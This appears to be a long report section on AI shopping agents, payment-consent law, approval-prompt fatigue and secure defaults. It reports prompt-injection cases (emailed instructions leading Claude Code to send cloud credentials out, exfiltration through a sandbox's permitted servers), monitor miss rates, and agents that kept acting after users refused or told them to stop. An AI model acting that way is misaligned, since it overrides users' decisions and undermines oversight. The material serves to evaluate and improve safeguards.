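Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes in size 5, allows it to pay without asking, and caps spending at £200. If the agent buys a size 8 pair for £180, the cap has worked as designed but hasn't prevented the mistake, because it limits how much the agent spends and not what it buys.

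Suppose the agent doesn't notice that its first order succeeded and orders again on each of the next four days. The cost depends on what "£200" meant.

| Type of limit | Purchases that go through | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| £200 per purchase | 5 | £900 |
| £200 per day | 5 | £900 |
| £200 per month | 1 | £180 |

A per-purchase limit doesn't cap total spending. If the agent can make *n* purchases, the user can lose *n* times the limit, which in this case would be £1,000 if each pair had cost the full £200. A monthly limit of £200 would leave £20 after the first order and block the second, saving her £720. The daily limit fails here only because the orders are a day apart. If the agent had placed all five in one afternoon, the daily limit would have blocked four of them.

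If a settings page offers only a "£200 limit", the user can't tell which kind of limit she has chosen. A cumulative limit must also count pending payments. Some shops reserve the money and collect it later, and Link gives merchants up to seven days to collect it. If the software counted only completed payments, all five orders could pass before the first counted towards the limit.

### Did the user authorise the payment?

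When money leaves an account wrongly, the first legal question in the UK, the EU and the US is whether the customer authorised the payment. Lawmakers and regulators wrote these rules for people, including those who lose their cards or lend them to relatives.

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if the payer was grossly negligent in protecting the card. The rules don't entitle a payer to a refund because the goods were wrong.

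If the user approved the £180 total on her phone, she authorised the payment and the bank has a complete defence. The case is harder if the agent bought without asking. If she had agreed with her bank that the agent could spend up to £200 at a time, the bank could say she consented in advance to all five payments. She could reply that she consented only to one pair of size 5 shoes, not to any purchase up to £200. That reply seems reasonable if the bank received a mandate describing the shoes, but it is much weaker if the only record is her chat with the agent and the bank never saw it.

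The same applies to a payment that exceeds the limit. If the bank or wallet had agreed to enforce a £200 limit but let through a £230 payment, the user has a strong case that she never consented to it. If she only typed the limit into a chat and let the agent use her stored card, the bank saw an ordinary card payment from her own browser.

The customer's one advantage is that, if she denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment properly. A record that someone used her card or login is not necessarily enough. A mandate signed on her device would be better evidence, though it could help either her or the bank.

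An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court might treat it as the user's tool rather than apply the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Under agency law, an employer usually has to pay for a foolish purchase that an employee had authority to make. For the first £180 purchase, the user would probably have to pay under either approach. The outcomes could differ when the agent ignores its instructions, because an employee can exceed their authority, but a court might treat whatever a tool does as the act of the person using it.

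If prompt injection triggers a payment, the person who asked for a summary of her invoices has a stronger claim than the shoe buyer that it was unauthorised, because she never agreed to pay anyone. Her bank might respond that she was grossly negligent in giving the agent her login. UK banks must also reimburse many people whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. It is unclear how that scheme would treat a payment where the fraudster deceived only the software.

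The UK's regulations came from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, so EU law follows the same pattern, with €50 in place of £35.

US law deals more directly with delegation and is less generous to the consumer. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from bank accounts, defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login. Under the official commentary, if that person, such as a relative or colleague, exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

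If that rule extends to AI agents, a customer who shared a banking password would bear the cost of all five orders. The newsletter writer Beliūnas (2026) takes this view in *Banks are locking out AI Agents*, arguing that sharing a password transfers liability under Regulation E. The customer could answer that the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. But the bank could reply that the company running the agent is an organisation, or that the customer made the payment herself with a new kind of tool. Credit card users have somewhat better protection, because US law caps their liability for unauthorised use at $50. However, a use isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority.

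Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech quoted by Pinsent Masons that the biggest issues include how users give agents consent for multiple transactions and who bears the loss from "erroneous or fraudulent transactions".

The user's best remedy for the shoes may be the right to cancel, rather than payment law. Consumers in the UK and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, so she could return all five pairs, though she might have to pay the postage. Most travel tickets are exempt, which matters for an agent whose UK partners include Trainline and easyJet. The US has no general federal right to cancel online purchases, but Meta says that Muse purchases made there with Link come with a return guarantee on eligible items. That would limit the effect of Link's rule that the user is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

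### Banks decide whether to let agents in

In October 2026, several US banks restricted outside agents. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) names Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, and reports that customers had been sharing their passwords with agents. Beliūnas also names Wells Fargo. According to International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026), the banks' concerns included unauthorised transactions, security and liability for payments.

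Sharing a password is a poor way to give an agent access to an account. The agent can usually do anything the customer can do online, and the customer can revoke its access only by changing the password. The bank may not be able to tell which of them logged in. According to Beliūnas, some of the banks that blocked agents are also helping to design an official access route for Meta's agents, so they may object more to password sharing than to agents themselves.

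British banks face the same decision as the American banks in these reports. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, promised to consider whether agent payments needed new or different rules. Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026) called this a notable step for a regulator that had preferred to apply its existing rules.

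More detailed expectations followed in late November in the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a week after the FCA and the other DRCF regulators had written jointly to companies launching personal agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms should work out:

- how to establish that they are dealing with an agent
- what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do
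- how customers can get help when something goes wrong
- whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, or that come from a wallet an agent controls
- what liabilities they would take on by accepting them.

The FCA therefore leaves each bank to decide whether to accept agent payments. A bank could refuse them all, or accept only those that carry a signed mandate. But the bank and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules, even if another company built the AI system. They must also understand how much autonomy the system has and be able to control its risks in real time.

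The FCA also warned technology companies that a business may need authorisation if its agent provides payment services, financial advice or credit broking, whatever the business calls itself. The regulator named no companies, but The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) notes that the warning came just after Muse's UK launch, and that Muse can renew car insurance. The FCA told consumers to find out what protection they would have if something went wrong, which is sensible advice but very hard to follow while the law on authorisation is so uncertain.

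On 30 November the FCA added examples of good and poor practice. The FCA said agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

The Mills Review, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, concludes that consumers must be able to give an agent "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority", according to a summary by Addleshaw Goddard. It also says firms should be able to verify the identity of both the agent and the person behind it, although the UK doesn't yet define an identity for agents.

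A stored card does badly by this standard. A one-time card like those Link issues does much better, as would a variable recurring payment with a monthly maximum, though neither shows that the agent bought the right thing.

The review also covers harm that spreads across the financial system. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes the risk that many firms will rely on similar models and suppliers. A popular agent's payment default could create the same problem, because one bad setting could cause the same mistaken payment in thousands of accounts before anyone changed it.

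### Amazon v. Perplexity

A customer may want an agent to have access to her account when the company that runs the service does not. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, has produced two opposite answers on whose permission counts under American anti-hacking law.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) summarises the arguments. Amazon complained that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and sent sensitive data to its own servers. Perplexity accused Amazon of seeking an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had aimed at breaking and entering.

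Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a platform can shut out a third party even if users willingly gave that party their logins. If the third party continues after a formal demand to stop, its access is unauthorised.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney took the same approach and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports her finding that Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, whatever permission the user had given. Amazon had also sent Perplexity demands to stop.

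The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. It held that when someone asks the assistant to act on Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its claims under either law.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The judges concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently".

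The decision concerned a temporary order, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court confined it to the facts presented. Those facts may not fit every agent. Comet runs on the user's computer, whereas Muse has its own browser on a machine in Meta's cloud and can keep working while the user is asleep. A shop that wanted to block Muse could argue that Meta's computers, not the user's, are visiting its site.

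The ruling also does not require Amazon to admit agents. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may turn to their terms of service instead, and Link warns its users that some websites already block automated purchases. A user's permission may protect the agent's maker from a CFAA claim, but the shop could still close the user's account for breaking its terms.

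The court's reasoning could also make it harder for a user to get her money back. If she is the one who enters Amazon when her agent does, a bank may argue that she also bought the shoes. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting hacking laws and did not decide who authorises a payment, but a bank's lawyers would have good reason to cite its reasoning.

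## Checking whether approval prompts protect users

Codex asks before its commands use the internet, and Meta says that Muse asks before it buys anything. But a prompt prevents harm only if the user notices that something is wrong with the request and refuses it. Most users get these prompts because they came with the product, not because they chose them, and people tend to keep default settings.

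### Why people keep the default

Changing a setting takes effort because the user has to find the right menu and work out what the options mean. Some people also take the default as a recommendation, reasonably assuming that the company knows its product better than they do. Others never learn that they can change the setting.

Some of the best evidence comes from pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Madrian and Shea studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan. Joining was voluntary both before and after the change. Of the employees hired under automatic enrolment, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to join. Many of the new participants also kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly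 to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with more than 73,000 participants. Defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of research. The effect varied widely and was stronger when people saw the default as a recommendation or as something they already had.

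Approval prompts are an unusual default because they keep interrupting the people who leave them on. An employee enrolled in a pension by default has nothing more to do, while a programmer may have to answer dozens of prompts a day. In August 2026, when Manual mode was still the default, Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks altogether or turned off prompts for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Vendors therefore can't assume that users will keep a protective default that irritates them.

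### Prompt fatigue on phones and in browsers

Phone makers faced this problem before AI agent makers did. In 2012, Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user could only accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the list during an installation. Only 3% of the people they surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

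People who accepted the list didn't necessarily want what followed. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded what apps accessed on 36 people's phones for a week and then asked the owners about it. The owners would have liked to block more than a third of the requests.

Browser warnings have a better record. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked past 70% of security certificate warnings, which often appear on harmless sites. But in both browsers, people clicked past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. Rare warnings that are usually right can evidently keep people's attention, whereas Windows Vista's frequent prompts became notorious.

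### How people respond when an agent asks

Even programmers, who should be better able than most users to judge a coding agent's requests, don't always read them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

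About 77% of the same people said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. These figures are self-reported by volunteers, who may overstate how carefully they read.

Anthropic's usage data suggests less scrutiny. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was promoting alternatives to prompts when it published these figures. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

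Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfectly careful user refuses just those 10, for an approval rate of 99%. A careless user who refuses 30 requests at random looks stricter, with an approval rate of 97%, but will probably approve all 10 dangerous ones.

A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

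The testers were not working on their own projects, so some may have approved the command because they had nothing to lose. That could make the 13.6% figure too pessimistic. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall during sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

The most useful comparison is in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks. Yan calls these actions overreach.

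One group decided on every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which allowed some actions and asked the user about the rest. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer plus prompts | Rules written in advance |
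|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that used rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. It also blocked about 15 points less than the reviewer group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

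The rules were weak because participants seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Before the simulation, participants had also said which actions the assistant should never take. They later received prompts about these actions in 56 cases and approved them in 24.

The reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions but left the decision to users, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions. This matters when comparing products, because Claude Code's reviewer blocks a risky action and usually leaves the agent to find another way, while the reviewer in this study only asked users for approval.

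Participants in Yan's first group did far better than Anthropic's testers. They read plain-language descriptions and answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which showed an overreach action. Someone using a real agent may see hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one, which is closer to the testers' situation. Yan's participants also had no money or data at risk, and some may have been glad of the extra help. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it.

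Even a careful refusal may not stop an agent. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests. Codex then stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether what it did complied with his refusals. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to.

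An approval prompt can also appear too late to protect the user. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with an attacker's command. Claude Code ran the command at startup, then asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

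### Predicting the user's answer

If people tire of prompts, software could learn their preferences and answer for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what personal data it could share. They then built a model that predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people.

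The model was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it made only high-confidence predictions. With no history for a user, its accuracy was 66.9%, which would be a poor basis for setting that user's default permissions on the first day.

Accuracy here means matching participants' choices, which weren't always good for them. According to Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, about 90% of participants shared information that a task didn't need in at least some scenarios. A predictor that matched their choices perfectly would share it too. Participants also withheld their Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that required them.

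Preferences also varied by topic. About 56% of participants chose to share data automatically for entertainment, but only 22% did for finance. A product that used someone's choices about film recommendations to set permissions for their bank account would probably get them wrong.

Learning from real prompts would also be risky because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Software that treated each click as a preference would make the user's least careful decisions permanent.

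### Three substitutes for constant prompts

| Substitute | What it stops | How it fails | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access beyond its limits, whatever the cause | Damage inside the limits, or through an address it permits | The limits, but little of what happens inside them |
| Automatic reviewer | Actions it judges dangerous or unauthorised | It misjudges the danger or what the user agreed to | Blocked actions, but no warning about those it wrongly allows |
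| Rules written in advance | Actions that match a "never" rule | The rule is too broad, or the software puts an action in the wrong category | The rules, but not every action they will cover |

A sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network. Anthropic later reported that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure also comes from the vendor, and it measures interruptions rather than harm prevented.

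The strongest evidence for sandboxes comes from an attack that got past both the user and the model. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague instructions to paste into Claude Code. They looked routine, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks actions against the user's wishes would have trouble catching this attack, because the instructions came from the user. A sandbox could have put the credentials out of reach or blocked the upload.

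But data can leak from a sandbox through addresses it is supposed to permit. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could therefore make Claude upload other files to those servers under the attacker's account. Anthropic now also checks whose credentials each request carries.

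A sandbox can also hide problems. Cowork's virtual machine kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators could get activity logs afterwards, but they couldn't watch the agent live.

An automatic reviewer can work where a sandbox would prevent useful tasks. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary agent actions in sessions run by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

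In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that replacing careful manual approval with the reviewer is arguably a step backwards.

The reviewer adds less protection against prompt injection than its test results suggest. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models running with the reviewer. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the reviewer had very few left to stop. In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer therefore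 made a bigger difference, although Codex remained easier to attack. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

A buyer can test how accurately a reviewer applies the user's consent by keeping the action the same and changing what the user has authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) does this with four versions of the authorisation for each scenario. The tester might, for example, ask an email agent to draft a reply in one session and to send the reply in another. The reviewer should let the agent send the reply only in the second session.

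Written rules are the easiest of the three to understand, but someone has to connect a phrase such as "delete something" to thousands of technical operations. Yan built a prototype that used a language model to do this. In simulations of "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The user study used categories assigned by hand, which avoided such errors, so rules might protect people even less in a real product.

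More specific rules could help. Yan suggests that a product could detect repeated approvals of messages to one person and offer a rule for that recipient only. Salerno and colleagues warn about fatigue, so the product should require the user to confirm such a rule, preferably not in the middle of a task.

These controls work best together. A sandbox can set limits that nobody should cross during ordinary work, and a reviewer can check risky actions within those limits. The user then gets fewer approval prompts and has more reason to read each one.

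### Do prompts still inform users and record consent?

Defenders of prompts can argue that even a tired user learns something from them, and that only the user knows certain facts. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email asking for the details of a family reunion. The agent may have no way to find out whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger.

Researchers tested six designs for involving users in permission decisions, across three scenarios. They found that users' answers could significantly improve privacy and security, and that help from AI could reduce the effort of deciding. No design was best in every scenario. The answers came from simulated users, so the results show what a user's knowledge could contribute but don't measure how often a real person would stop to apply it.

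Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two figures don't measure the same kind of decision, since some users who reject a plan may just want a better one. Still, the plan rejections show that users are willing to say no when a question is occasional and concerns the direction of their work.

The argument about consent is weaker. A record of approval can matter in a dispute, as it would for the shoe buyer whose bank had to show that she authorised a payment. But it proves only that someone clicked. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) suggests that companies also record how often the user has approved that type of action. A "user approved" entry is much less convincing if the same person approved every such request for two weeks.

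One click may also approve more than the user realised. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single task can set off many smaller actions across several services and other agents. If the user withdraws consent halfway through, another agent may carry on without being notified.

Feeling in control doesn't show that a prompt is working either. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a strong sense of control, including those whose rules let most of the overreach through. A vendor therefore can't show that its product is safe by citing user satisfaction.

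The objection therefore justifies keeping some prompts, particularly where the user has information the software lacks. To be useful as a record, each prompt should preserve what the user saw, such as the recipient, the amount or the files affected.

### Signs that a prompt has become a formality

A deployer can look for several signs in its own logs:

- **Users approve almost everything.** This is a reason to investigate, though it proves little if nearly all the requests were harmless.
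- **They answer faster than they could read.** Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a 40-word prompt takes about ten seconds. A typical response time of two seconds means that most people are recognising the box and clicking.
- **They treat serious and trivial requests alike.** If deleting a folder gets the same quick approval as opening a file, the prompt isn't making people consider the consequences.
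- **They refuse less often as the day goes on.** Anthropic's testers did this within a single session.
- **They turn the prompts off.** By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of active Claude Code users in the terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to let almost any command through.

Taking time over a prompt doesn't guarantee a good decision. In Yan's study, people who had chosen "ask" spent an average of nine seconds on each prompt and still approved most of the overreaching requests.

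The most direct check is to plant a bad request, as Anthropic did. A deployer could occasionally replace the text of a harmless prompt with a request that staff ought to refuse, such as sending a customer list to an unknown address. The test should be set up so that approving the request does nothing. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when. Some tests should come late in a long session. If most people approve the planted request, the deployer should block that action by default or restrict who can approve it, because the prompt isn't reliably stopping it.

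## What happened when software makers changed insecure defaults

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it.

Their argument is partly that designers of a large system will overlook some files, and with a fail-safe default an overlooked file stays closed. By contrast, an agent that can read everything except a list of forbidden folders is safe only if someone has thought of every sensitive folder.

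If a system wrongly refuses access to a file, someone who needs it will soon complain, but ordinary use may never reveal access that the system wrongly allows.

The same paper argues that protection must be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly. A default that blocks too much makes this harder, and companies that tightened their defaults have often struggled to satisfy both principles.

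### The Windows XP firewall

Microsoft shipped Windows XP with its firewall, which blocks unwanted connections from the network, switched off. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. The worm could infect an unpatched computer without the user doing anything. Nineteen research universities spent an average of almost $300,000 each over five weeks recovering from Blaster and its variants.

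Microsoft reacted to the Blaster worm within days. *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reported that new copies of XP would ship with different firewall settings. A year later, a free update called Service Pack 2 brought the change to existing computers. According to the US government alert *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (CISA, 2004), the update turned the firewall on in almost all configurations and could interfere with some programs.

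Microsoft's *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2* explains that the company didn't leave the choice of security settings to users because they had trouble finding security features and often ignored them for fear that "something might break". The update also disabled two network services that gave attackers a way in. *Part 2* of Microsoft's technical documentation adds that few people used these services.

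The evidence that the firewall worked is encouraging but doesn't isolate the firewall's effect. In eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, a Microsoft manager said that few computers with Service Pack 2 had Blaster or Sasser, a similar worm, and gave the firewall part of the credit. But the update also included earlier security fixes, which would explain some of the low infection rate.

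The eWeek opinion column *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?* later argued that firewalls had done more than patches to stop such worms, because users still didn't patch enough. It predicted that firewalls would also block attacks on a newly discovered Windows flaw. The Conficker worm then used that flaw to infect millions of computers. Later versions also spread on USB drives, which a network firewall doesn't check.

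### Windows Vista's approval prompts

Before Windows Vista, most home users had a single account with full administrator powers, and every program they ran had those powers too. A virus could therefore change almost anything on the computer. Vista, released to consumers in 2007, introduced User Account Control, which gave programs only ordinary rights by default, even when an administrator ran them. The user had to approve a prompt before a program could change the system.

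*User Account Control*, published in October 2008 by Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, reported that in Vista's first months people saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, and that Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts, and 91% after an update. As with Claude Code, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

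Vista's prompts had more effect on software companies than on users, many of whom clicked through them. The prompts reduced the access that programs asked for, because unnecessary prompts annoyed customers and gave companies a reason to stop demanding administrator rights. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149, though some of the fall may reflect people installing less software as their computers aged.

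After Microsoft redesigned the User Account Control prompts for Windows 7, 83% of participants in its tests could explain why a prompt had appeared. Microsoft also removed some prompts, and Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reports that an executive gave "click fatigue" as the reason. According to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*, users no longer saw a prompt for routine jobs such as pairing a Bluetooth device. Security researchers soon found that malware could avoid the prompts by misusing Windows components that Microsoft had exempted from them.

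### Office macros from the internet

A macro is a small program inside a document, such as one that updates a monthly sales report. For years, Microsoft Office showed a warning when a document contained macros, with a button to enable them. Criminals used emailed documents to persuade people to click the button. Microsoft had long recommended that organisations block macros in files from the internet, but left the decision to them.

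In February 2022 Microsoft announced that five Office programs would block macros in files from the internet by default. Office would check for the Mark of the Web, a label Windows attaches to many of these files. A user who trusted a blocked file could still run its macros after saving the file and removing the label. Administrators could also exempt trusted publishers and folders.

Microsoft paused its default blocking of Office VBA macros in July 2022 after complaints, then improved its instructions. It resumed the blocking on 27 July, according to Petri's *Microsoft to Resume Blocking Office VBA Macros By Default on July 27* (2022). One person whose firm made Excel reports for clients complained that the clients raised the problem every day.

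Attackers had already begun to adapt. *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), from Proofpoint, which sells email security, found that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Many business users didn't yet have the new default, so some attackers had apparently changed their methods because of the announcement alone. The decline continued, and IBM later measured a 93% fall over a year in spam carrying documents with malicious macros.

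These figures count macros rather than infections, and attackers found other ways in. In Proofpoint's data, campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175% over the same months. Windows labelled a container file, such as a disc image, as coming from the internet but didn't label the document inside it, so Office didn't block the document's macros.

Microsoft fixed this for disc images in November 2022. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* reports that attackers then used fewer disc images and turned to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that no single technique had reliably replaced macros, which suggests the new default made attacks harder.

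### Public cloud storage

Amazon's cloud storage has always been private by default, as AWS's *Heads-Up* points out, although people often say it became so in 2023. Customers could still make a "bucket", or storage area, public by mistake, and many large data leaks began this way.

In 2018 Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced a second safeguard, Block Public Access, which overrides settings that would otherwise expose a bucket. In April 2023 AWS began turning it on for all new buckets. A customer who wants a public bucket now has to remove the block, which requires a specific permission. AWS told customers in *Advanced Notice* (2022) that existing buckets would not change.

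The monitoring company Datadog measured the effect among its customers. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2024) reports that the share of buckets with the block rose from 73% to 79% in a year, but the share that were effectively public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share of public storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6%. Microsoft had begun blocking public access for new storage accounts in November 2023.

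Amazon's result could look disappointing for at least two reasons even if the new default worked. Buckets created through the AWS website already had the block by default, so the 2023 change affected only those created by other means, such as scripts. Many buckets are also public on purpose, for example because they hold website images. The security company Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* (2025). Datadog's figures don't separate accidental exposure from deliberate publication, so we can't tell from them how many leaks the new default prevented.

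By 2025, adoption of these blocks was levelling off. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) notes that the AWS default doesn't cover buckets created before April 2023, and that public storage was still leaking medical and financial records.

### Multi-factor login

With multi-factor login, a thief who has the password also needs something else, such as a code from the user's phone. Microsoft offered this option to business customers years before making it a default, but few used it. The analyst Miller (2025) reports that when Microsoft first offered it to all Office 365 customers, less than 2% of monthly users had it. Microsoft admitted that it had persuaded fewer customers to adopt its protections than it would have liked.

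In October 2019, Microsoft began turning on a package called security defaults, which includes multi-factor login, for new customer organisations. Most organisations left it on. In May 2022, Microsoft said the package protected more than 30 million organisations, which had 80% fewer compromised accounts than Microsoft's customers overall. The protected organisations were mostly newer and may have been less attractive targets, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the package.

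Microsoft's *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) also reported that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts lacked multi-factor login. The protection this implies depends on what share of all accounts lacked it. If 2% of accounts had multi-factor login and it did nothing, 98% of hacked accounts would still have lacked it. With the same 2%, a figure of 99.9% would mean that accounts with multi-factor login were about 95% less likely to be hacked. Adoption was probably higher by 2022, which would make the difference larger.

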